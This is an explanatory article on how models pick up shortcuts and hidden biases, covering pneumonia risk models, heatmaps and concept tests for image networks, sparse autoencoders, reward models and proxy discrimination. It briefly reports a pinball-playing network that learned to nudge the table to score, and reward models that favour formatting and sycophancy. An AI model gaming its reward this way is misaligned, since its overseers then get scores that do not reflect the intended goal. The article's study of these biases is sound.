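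In this explanation, asthma is a surrogate for early and intensive care, which was not among the inputs. The target was also a surrogate. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) points out that the labels accurately recorded who died under the care each patient actually received. The intended target was the risk if all patients received the same care. For an admission decision, the most useful number would be the risk if the patient went home.

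The data could not supply that number. Lengerich and colleagues describe them as records of inpatients at 78 American hospitals. Weighting the cases cannot correct for the absence of patients treated at home, because those patients had no chance of being included.

The asthma curve could also reflect which patients were admitted. If doctors admit asthmatic patients with mild pneumonia but send home other patients who are just as ill, the asthmatic inpatients will be healthier on average and die less often, even if their treatment is no better. A model can adjust for this only as far as its inputs measure how ill people are. The curve would look the same, but the fault would be sample bias from selection. The doctors' account was a judgement about what probably happened, and the curve alone cannot confirm it.

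### The patterns that the rules had missed

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 inputs for 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. The model reached an AUC of 0.857 on held-out patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. These differences are small, so a readable model can match opaque ones on data of this kind.

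The asthma pattern showed up again, along with two similar patterns that the 1990s project had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. In the newer model of Lengerich and colleagues, chest pain lowers the predicted odds of death by more than 30% and chronic lung disease by 18%. The 1990s project missed chest pain, the largest of the three effects, because its rule-based method never produced a rule about it.

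Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get care earlier and more aggressively, which would make both inputs surrogates for care. They recommend investigating further before removing or editing the terms. The selection of inpatients is a possible explanation here too.

A strange-looking curve may also be correct. One of the model's ten pair terms combines age and cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest adults. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to the difference between childhood and adult cancers, which would make it a real medical pattern.

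### Values that nobody recorded

In the pneumonia data, a value of 0 often means nobody took the measurement or staff assumed it was normal. Most patients have a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The model gives these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors rarely order the test for someone who looks healthy. The 0 is thus a surrogate for the doctor's impression of the patient, and it would stop being informative at a hospital that tested everyone.

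The model's risk curve for heart rate was high at very slow and very fast rates, as expected, but flat between about 40 and 120 beats per minute, a range that includes both healthy and worrying rates. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no recorded heart rates in that range. The value was 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had considered their heart rates normal.

In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) calculated that patients with a 0 get a score of −0.04, while a patient with a recorded rate of 80 would get +0.22. The healthy rate raises the predicted odds of death by about 30% compared with leaving the field at 0. No data support the height of the curve at 80, because the software filled the gap between the two ends.

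This sample bias comes from how heart rates were recorded, and earlier users of the dataset had not noticed it. A held-out test cannot detect it because no test patient has a heart rate in the gap either. The model may work well at hospitals that keep entering 0 for normal rates, but could be dangerous once a monitor supplies the real numbers. Caruana and colleagues left open what the risk in the gap should be. Chen, Tan and colleagues suggest using roughly the risk of the patients coded as 0, assuming that those patients' real heart rates fall in the gap.

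Replacing missing values with an average leaves a different trace. MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive-care patients from one American hospital, includes the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. A low ratio is a bad sign. The ratio was missing for 60% of patients, and someone had filled in the average, 323.6. The risk curve dips sharply at exactly that value.

Chen, Tan and colleagues explain that clinicians often skip the measurement when a quick fingertip check suggests that the patient has enough oxygen. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), 94.2% of patients without a recorded ratio had no breathing tube, compared with about 40% of patients with a recorded ratio. A missing ratio is therefore a surrogate for being relatively well. The dip barely affects overall accuracy, since it gives most of the patients at that value the right prediction. But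 it endangers the few whose measured ratio really is about 323, because they are assigned the low risk of the healthier patients who share that number.

Two more sophisticated ways of filling the gaps, which estimate missing values from similar patients or from the other inputs, did not solve the problem. They produced ratios that were probably far too low. This reduced the predicted risk of genuinely ill patients over a wide range, without the sharp dip that had revealed the problem with the simpler method.

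Software can look for some of these traces. Chen, Tan and colleagues wrote a program that checks for an unusually sharp spike at the average value of each input. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous inputs in MIMIC-II, including one whose spike was too faint for the researchers to have noticed.

Giving missing values their own code also provides a way to test whether they are missing at random. If they are, patients with missing values should have average risk, so the model's score for that code should be zero. In simulations with 30% of values missing, this check gave a false alarm in 0.5% of datasets, compared with 5.5% for a standard statistical test. However, it detected only 89% of the datasets with non-random gaps, while the standard test detected all of them.

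### Jumps at particular ages

In the pneumonia model, the risk from age is flat until 50, then rises, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which can change how active people are, their health insurance and how soon they see a doctor. If so, age is partly a surrogate for insurance or access to care, and the model might be wrong in a country with a different retirement age.

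They are less sure about the jump at 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an accident of fitting, since the error bars are wider there. They suggest training on another sample to see whether it persists. The curve also falls after age 100. They think this is probably overfitting, because so few patients are that old, but they also suggest that people who live that long may be unusually robust.

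Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, advises developers to be wary of jumps at round numbers, which he says almost always come from human behaviour or policy. Neither 67 nor 86 is round, so that rule doesn't establish the cause of either jump.

### Treatment that starts at a threshold

Lengerich and colleagues studied how round numbers in medical practice get into risk curves. Suppose doctors treat a share q(x) of patients whose test result is x. The observed risk is then a mixture:

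observed risk(x) = q(x) × risk with treatment + (1 − q(x)) × risk without treatment

In an invented example, the risk without treatment rises steadily with a test result x and reaches 20% at x = 5, and treatment halves the risk. If doctors treat everyone above 5 and nobody below, the observed risk drops from 20% to 10% at the threshold. If they follow the threshold only loosely, the observed risk peaks and then declines gradually. In both cases the test result becomes partly a surrogate for treatment, so a model learns that patients just above the threshold are safer than those just below, although they would be in more danger without treatment.

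The pneumonia data contain patterns of this kind. Creatinine is a waste product in the blood, and a level above 5 mg/dL indicates advanced kidney trouble, yet in the model it is associated with a lower risk of death. To find such patterns automatically, Lengerich and colleagues compare two versions of a curve at each possible threshold:

T = log-likelihood with the jump − log-likelihood with a straight line in its place

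A large T means the observed outcomes fit the jump better than a smooth change. A second test checks for places where a rising curve turns downward. It does not flag valleys, because a low point in the middle of a curve is usually the healthy range.

They applied these methods to three versions of the MIMIC data, which together cover three decades at the same hospital. The newest version, with 76,540 hospital stays, also let them check which treatments patients received. Risk was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 and fell at higher levels. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. Patients with a blood sodium level above 155 also had a lower risk than those at 145, although 155 is further from the healthy range. The risk began to fall at around 150, where fluid and electrolyte treatment increased.

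This is better evidence than the doctors' explanation of the asthma rule, because the change in treatment is visible in the records. But it is still only an association, and there are other possible explanations. People on long-term dialysis may have high creatinine but be fairly stable, which would also lower the risk at high levels. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies are needed to establish the cause, and that some apparent jumps may be due to sparse data.

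The curves also changed over time. The rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen became much less steep, and jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, though one at 80 remained. A model trained on the oldest records could therefore have sample bias even if it stayed at the same hospital, because it could reflect the effects of practices the hospital has since abandoned.

### Newborns and thousands of curves

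Caruana and colleagues trained their second model on data from 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Its age curve was odd. Babies up to two months old had a score of −0.04, but those aged 3 to 15 months had a slightly raised risk, a level the curve did not reach again until age 45.

One explanation is how the hospital records births. A baby born there counts as a patient, so if the baby goes home and is admitted within the first few weeks, that stay counts as a readmission. For most other patients, the first admission means they were ill. This suggests sample bias from how the data were recorded, since the same label covers two different situations. Caruana and colleagues also note that hospitals do not send home newborns who seem to be at risk, and that most newborns are healthy. These explanations can all be true. The effect on predictions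 is small, since a score of −0.04 lowers the odds by 4%.

In the same model's curve for outpatient visits, a few recent visits raise the predicted risk of readmission, while 100 to 200 in a year lower it. Many of the people with so many visits are dialysis patients who come once or twice a week, so a very high count is a surrogate for regular care.

Finding such patterns takes more work in the readmission model, which has 4,456 terms, than in the pneumonia model, which has 56. Caruana and colleagues illustrate the readmission model with three patients and the six largest terms for each. One patient had a predicted readmission risk of about 93%, and the top six terms were all drugs, several of them for cancer. Together these terms add 1.54 to the log-odds, but going from the baseline of 8.91% to 93% takes an increase of about 4.9. A doctor can therefore read all six curves and still not see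 where more than two thirds of the increase comes from.

Language models may be able to help find these biases. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) planted flaws in clinical models and had a language model query them without seeing their curves. One additive model had the effect of age reversed. Another had its log-odds lowered by 1.0 for patients with systolic blood pressure above 179, much like the drop a treatment threshold can leave. The language model found both flaws in all three runs, and so did a conventional audit script.

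Both flaws were large, changing the affected patients' log-odds by at least 1 on average. In a logistic regression, the script found a reversed effect with an average change of 0.58, but the language model missed it in every run. The asthma effect is even smaller, at 0.22.

### How much depends on the fitting method

An additive model's curves show exactly how that model makes its predictions, but another additive model may fit the same data equally well with different curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several fitting methods on ten datasets. The average AUCs of the four best methods differed by less than 0.2 percentage points, yet their curves sometimes supported opposite conclusions. On records of defendants in Broward County, one model showed a strong effect of race on reoffending and another showed almost none.

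The model with almost no race effect came from a greedy method, which at each step adjusts the curve for the input that reduces the error most. If race is correlated with stronger inputs, their curves can absorb its effect. The same problem arose with the hospital tag and the site code, where equally accurate models divided the effect differently among their inputs. The explainable boosting machine adjusts every input in turn, so it is more likely to show an effect of race if there is one in the data. Chang and colleagues prefer it for this reason, though they say there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the true causes.

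The choice of method also affects whether a model shows sudden changes in risk. On MIMIC-II, models built from decision trees showed dips in risk at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to treatment thresholds. Models built from smooth curves missed these dips. But when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, neither of which was in that curve.

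A tree-based model can show what looks like a treatment threshold when there is none in the data. This applies to Lengerich and colleagues, who also use tree-based models. Their error bars help identify jumps that rest on few patients, but the treatment records are more convincing evidence because they do not depend on the shape of the curve.

### Right for an insurer, wrong for a doctor

Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. An insurer may want to predict how many pneumonia patients will die under the care they normally receive. As Caruana points out, counting asthma as lowering the risk makes that prediction more accurate. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what could happen without that care, so the same model is dangerous for that decision.

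Neither use justifies treating the curves as causal. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves rest on correlations and that some would change if a developer added or removed an input and retrained the model. The jump at 67, for example, could come from overfitting, other inputs, something nobody measured, or a real change at that age. Lengerich and colleagues note that if software treated the creatinine curve as causal, it might recommend withholding treatment to keep a patient's creatinine high, or even giving treatment to raise it.

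The insurer's model is also safe only while doctors keep treating patients as before. If hospitals used its predictions to send asthmatic patients home, more of them would die, and the low risk estimates would no longer be accurate for the insurer.

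## How are these biases found in neural networks?

A doctor can look at a model's risk curve for age and object to it, but neural networks usually work on inputs that mean nothing individually. A photograph of 500 by 400 pixels has 200,000 of them, and no expert can say how much any one pixel should count towards the answer "horse", because the same pixel may show a mane in one picture and a fence in the next. Words are easier to interpret, but even a word like "not" can be good evidence in one sentence and a shortcut in another.

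An inspector therefore has to group pixels or words into something a person can judge, such as a tag, a rider or a habit of phrasing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives "Did the 'human' concept matter?" as an example of a question people want to ask about an image classifier. Inspectors can look at where the important pixels lie, collect examples of a concept, write a pattern as a rule a computer can run, or train a second network to find recurring patterns inside the first.

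### Tracing a prediction back to the pixels

A neural network is a stack of layers, in which each neuron combines weighted signals from the layer below and passes on a result. Layer-wise relevance propagation goes through the stack backwards. It starts with the output, for example the score for "horse", and divides it among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule as:

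Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i in the layer below contributed to it. The shares of each neuron add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. This is the conservation rule, and it means that the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output:

Σ Rₚ = f(x)

In an invented example, the score for "horse" is 1.0 and two neurons have relevances of 0.8 and 0.2. The 0.8 neuron received 3 units from the pixels of a printed tag and 1 from those of the animal, so 0.6 of its relevance goes to the tag and 0.2 to the animal. The 0.2 neuron received 1 unit from the tag and 3 from the animal, so 0.05 goes to the tag and 0.15 to the animal. In total, the tag has a relevance of 0.65 and the animal 0.35, which add up to the score of 1.0.

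Relevance propagation divides the model's output among the pixels, and software displays the resulting scores as a heatmap over the image. Many other heatmaps are based on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. As with Shapley values, scores that add up to the output can still mislead, so a bright patch is only a reason to change that part of the image and see whether the output changes.

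### The tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for these biases using PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers. They examined a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent test scores on categories such as horses, cars and trains.

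For some horse pictures, the two models' heatmaps were completely different. The network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated in the lower left corner, on a source tag similar to a copyright notice. The researchers searched the dataset and found the tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures and hardly any others. Nobody had noticed this before because people rarely look through all the pictures in a dataset of ten thousand.

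The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's confidence in its answer but barely changed the network's answer. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This is the same test as swapping the hospital tag on an X-ray, except that here the researchers used the heatmap to find what to swap. The test score had not revealed the problem because the test pictures had the same tags.

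The same team found a similar problem in a neural network that played a video pinball game better than people. After long training, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch. The game's software allowed this, but a real machine would probably have registered a tilt and ended the turn.

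### Clustering the heatmaps

Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, and an inspector may never reach the strange ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, an algorithm that links similar items and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
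4. Decide which groups are worth a look from the eigenvalues, a series of numbers calculated from the links. A large gap between one eigenvalue and the next means that the groups are well separated.
5. If useful, plot the heatmaps as points on a flat map, with similar ones close together.

For the Fisher vector classifier, this produced four "strategies" for recognising a horse:

- a horse and its rider
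- a source tag on an upright picture
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag on a wide picture

The tag probably appears twice because shrinking upright and wide pictures to the same shape puts it in different places. The software separates the groups, but a person has to judge whether the model should rely on the feature behind each one. A copyright notice is easy to reject because it has nothing to do with horses. Hurdles are harder to judge because they do tend to appear near horses, but a model that relies on them may miss a horse in a field.

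SpRAy was more useful on the neural network, where the researchers had already checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand and found nothing wrong. The clustering showed that the network recognised aeroplanes in several very distinct ways, one of which depended on the edges of the image. The network accepts only square images, so the developers' software pads the others at the borders. Aeroplane pictures mostly have plain blue sky at the borders, so the padding looks smooth and uniform. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

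The developers had added the padding themselves. New photographs from another source might not have exposed it, since the same software would have padded them in the same way. SpRAy needs a group of images large enough to stand out, so it can miss a shortcut that affects only a few.

### Testing a concept

SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies, so it works best when a shortcut has a fixed place in the image. A texture or a person's gender can appear anywhere. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method in which the inspector defines a concept by supplying examples. To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, the inspector collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. The inspector runs both sets through the network and records the activations, which are the outputs of the neurons in one layer,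 then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped activations from the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing from "not striped" towards "striped".

The next step is to measure how the zebra score h changes when the activations of a picture move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(activations of x) · v

If S is positive, more stripiness would raise the zebra score for that picture. The concept's overall score, called TCAV, is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. TCAV ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises every picture's score by a tiny amount gets the maximum score of 1.0.

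Even random pictures produce a vector, which may get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of a network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

When the method was applied to two widely used image networks, red mattered for fire engines, as one would hope. The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the category "apron", and the category "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to the race of the people in the picture, although neither network had labels for gender or race. Of the concepts tested for dumbbells, "arms" was the most important, presumably because the training pictures often showed somebody lifting one. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough for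 these tests.

An eye doctor helped inspect a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1 (mild disease), the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. It also often graded mild cases as moderate, as one would expect from this sensitivity. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

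Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same information from heatmaps. They planted an artefact by writing captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on datasets in which different shares of the captions were wrong. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions. The concept scores closely matched the results. Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

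The heatmaps in that experiment came from two gradient-based methods, so the result may not carry over to relevance propagation. It does show why editing the picture is necessary. Concept vectors have the opposite weakness, because someone has to think of the concept first. An inspector who had never thought of source tags would not have collected pictures of them. The example pictures can also have sample bias. The striped pictures that most resembled the concept "CEO" were pinstripes, so a vector for "CEO" partly represents suits.

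### Writing shortcuts as rules

Patterns in text can be described more precisely. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model write each suspected shortcut as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. Their main test uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Earlier researchers had found that negation words often appear in the contradictions and that pairs with many words in common are often entailments, so the results could be checked against these known patterns.

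UNMASK works in five stages:

1. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that should not decide the answer, each with its line of code. For MNLI it proposed 625.
2. The software removes duplicates and repairs or discards faulty code, which left 172 patterns.
3. It runs the code on 5,000 training examples and tests whether each pattern occurs with one of the labels more often than chance would explain, allowing for the number of tests. The association has to hold again on examples set aside for this purpose. The ten highest-ranked patterns go forward.
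4. It looks at examples that have the pattern but not its usual label. A classifier that relies on the pattern will still choose the usual label too often.
5. A language model makes small edits that remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a language model from another company checks that the answer still holds. The researchers then measure how far the classifier's probability for the usual label falls.

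They count a pattern as used if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers and tested each three times. BERT used 9 of the 10 patterns and RoBERTa used 6. The table lists 6 of the 10 patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

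| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Fall after removal (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is" or "was" in first, "no" or "none" in second | contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | yes | no |
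| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | yes | no |
| "Always" or "every" in first, "never" or "no" in second | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | no | no |

A correlation in the data therefore does not reliably show what a model uses. Both models learned from the same sentences, but for three of the patterns that BERT used, RoBERTa's probability fell by less than 3 points. Both models relied on plain negation, which had the lowest odds ratio of the ten patterns.

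The last row is less clear. Ravuru and Srivastava cite its pattern as a strong correlation that neither model exploits. But the average fall of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 for negation words, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm an effect.

They repeated the process on two collections of film reviews, where the classifier has to tell positive from negative. The patterns that passed the statistical filter were words such as "stupid" and "superb", with average odds ratios of around 5. Five patterns in one collection and eight in the other occurred often enough to test, and by this test BERT used none of them. The average fall was less than 1 point. BERT may still use the word "stupid", because the edit has to leave the review negative, so the classifier can rely on the other signs of a bad review that remain. The result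 comes from a single training run.

A third test used online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns involved race, religion or sexual orientation, although the language model had no information about which groups the dataset's creators had in mind. On BERT, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 49 points. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67 points, the most of any pattern. BERT's reliance on insults is reasonable because they are a large part of what makes a comment toxic.

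Ravuru and Srivastava note that an edit can change more than the pattern. Of the 100 accepted edits they checked, 94 kept the correct answer. If an input contains several patterns, the software removes them together, so the measured fall is an upper limit for each one. This matters for MNLI, where three of the ten patterns are versions of word overlap. The software also can't test for shortcuts such as topic or writing style, because nobody can express them as a simple rule.

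### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers look for less obvious patterns in a language model's activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which is a particular combination of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activations x of one part of the model as:

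x = b + Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction, or feature, and fᵢ(x) is how active it is for this input. The term b is a constant, and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce, which was 1–15% of the variation here. Training penalises the error and the total activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x. A person finds out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

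They then tested whether people could use these features to remove a shortcut. They trained a classifier based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their professional biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so no held-out test could have revealed that the classifier relied on it.

Their method is called SHIFT:

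1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy by calculating what would happen if its activity were zero. This selected 67 features.
2. Read what activates each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task. They judged 55 to be irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. Set those features to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with the features still off.

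The table gives the accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which should be 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
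| The same features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the classifier did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. Switching off single neurons worked much worse, even though the researchers chose them using balanced data that SHIFT did not use. They gave up on having people choose the neurons because almost none were interpretable. Marks and colleagues argue that SHIFT does not require knowing the shortcut in advance. But they had created this shortcut themselves, so the result is weaker evidence about biases that inspectors do not expect.

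The test has since become a standard benchmark. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeats it on Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, using a language model instead of a person to judge the features. Removing the unwanted features improved the biased classifier for both models.

### Reward models

Companies train chatbots using reward models, which score responses as a surrogate for human judgement. A chatbot will therefore learn whatever the reward model scores highly. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of UNMASK on a set of human preferences, length and formatting were among the strongest patterns. They did not test a reward model, so these patterns are only correlations in the data.

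Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested reward models for a bias towards formatting. They had a language model write 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one with headings, lists and other formatting and one in plain text. They ran the pairs through a reward model and scored each autoencoder feature by how much more active it was on the formatted version and how consistent the difference was. Then they set the top ten features to zero. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on a benchmark's hard cases, which are designed to expose a preference for style over content. Overall performance changed little.

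Most of the formatting features were in the first few layers, where one would expect simple surface patterns, but the researchers searched only the first ten layers. Their autoencoders were trained on the base language model, before it was trained as a reward model, and reproduced the activations of later layers poorly. The researchers would have missed any bias that arises in those later layers.

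Less visible habits are harder to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports attempts to remove a single direction for sycophancy, the tendency to favour whatever answer the user has suggested. The researchers measured how often a reward model that had the right answer switched to the user's wrong one. Removing the direction cut this rate from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model on one set of questions, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% for another model on arithmetic questions.

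*BiasReducer* (2026) trains chosen features of an autoencoder to represent named attributes, such as length or confidence, using responses rewritten to be longer or shorter. This makes the features easier to identify than in SHIFT, where people have to work out what each one means. However, someone has to name the bias first, as with concept activation vectors.

### Doubts about the features

An autoencoder can reproduce activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a serious problem for finding bias because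 an artefact such as a source tag may appear in only a small share of the data.

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions that could learn very little. In one version, the directions started out random and had to stay close to their starting points. It scored nearly as well as normal autoencoders on three standard tests:

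| Test | Nearly random directions | Normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model describe what activates a feature? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Does a single feature identify a concept? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Can one fact be edited without changing others? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A sensible label for a feature is therefore little evidence that the language model uses that feature. With tens of thousands of directions, some will match a recognisable concept by chance. When the directions were kept completely fixed during training, the editing score fell to about 0.6, so training them does add something. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests and not "a verdict against SAEs". Their tests did not include SHIFT. The main evidence for SHIFT is the accuracy on balanced data, which does not depend on whether people labelled the features correctly.

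Chance is also a problem when someone searches for features related to a task. If none of 32,000 features had anything to do with the sentiment of a review, about 1,600 would still pass an ordinary 5% significance test. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, deals with this by creating a decoy for every feature. The decoys have the same correlations with each other as the real features but no link to the label of their own. A classifier receives both, and each feature gets a score:

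Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its decoy|

A useless feature is as likely to rank below its decoy as above it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance. Enkhbayar set the threshold so that no more than about 10% of the selected features should be false discoveries, and 129 of the 512 features passed.

He concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but a feature can also fail because there are too few data to confirm it. The 512 were the most active of 32,768 features, so a rare artefact would probably have been excluded before testing. Choosing by activity can also select uninformative features. In one experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), ranking features by how often they were active produced a list of "most interpretable" features that all responded most strongly to the word "the".

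Even a genuine correlation may not reveal much about what the model does with a feature, as with the patterns in MNLI. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this on four combinations of language model and autoencoder. They switched off single features and compared the change in the model's output with two predictions. The prediction based on correlation got the direction of the change right in 17–35% of cases, and the one based on the model's gradients got it right in 91–97%. The correlation-based figure can be below 50% because that method often predicts no change. It uses only the last word of the prompt, and many features are active elsewhere.

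One of their examples is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which a model gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Switching off the feature with the strongest statistical association barely changed the probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. SHIFT selects features by their estimated effect on the classifier, so this criticism applies less to it than to methods that rank features by correlation.

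A feature for gender may also carry other information. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove gender from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Switching off the gender features roughly halved a measure of gender imbalance in image searches. But in the group where the model was worst at recognising hair colour, its AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some of this loss may have come from replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's approximation. Another method using the same features kept the AUC at 0.75 but reduced the imbalance by less.

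Finally, the list of features depends on the training run. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report that two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds often learn different features, and that about 20% of the features in a small standard autoencoder are never active. They propose a training constraint that almost eliminates inactive features and makes the rest more consistent between runs. On a benchmark based on SHIFT, the constraint improved results for a small Pythia model in every case, but for Gemma-2-2B only when the autoencoder could use more features at once. Some differences between runs remain, so a bias missing from one autoencoder's features may still appear in another's.

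## How do you tell that an input is standing in for something else?

An input can stand in for a forbidden attribute, as postal codes can for ethnicity, or for something nobody recorded, as asthma apparently did for intensive care. But almost every input correlates with something, so correlation alone is a poor test.

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) define proxy use by two conditions. Some step in the model's computation must be associated with the hidden attribute, and that step must influence the output. Their examples involve a bank that decides on home loans in a place where some postal codes are mostly white and others mostly Black.

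| The bank's rule | Can the inputs reveal race? | Proxy use? |
|---|---|---|
| Use race itself | yes | yes |
| Lend in the mostly white postal codes | yes | yes |
| Lend in one mostly white and one mostly Black postal code | yes | no |
| Lend in the mostly white postal codes, and also to people who show little interest in a loan | yes | yes |

In the third row, the postal code affects the decision and could reveal an applicant's race, but the bank sorts the codes in a way that has nothing to do with race. In the fourth row, the bank sorts applicants by race and hides this by making extra offers to people who will probably turn them down, which evens out the approval rates. Comparing approvals by race would show no difference, so someone would have to read the rule to find the sorting step.

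Given enough inputs, a model can predict almost any attribute from them, so a ban on inputs that reveal race would rule out most models. Datta and colleagues therefore require the association to run both ways. The step must predict the attribute, and the attribute must predict the step:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

Here X is the result of the step, Z is the hidden attribute, and H measures uncertainty, so H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X when Z is known. The score d is 1 if X and Z determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if two equally large groups live in two areas, with 90% of each group in its own area, d is 0.36.

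To measure influence, they replace the result of the step with the result for a randomly chosen person, and count how often the decision changes:

ι = Pr[ f(x, u(x)) ≠ f(x, u(x′)) ]

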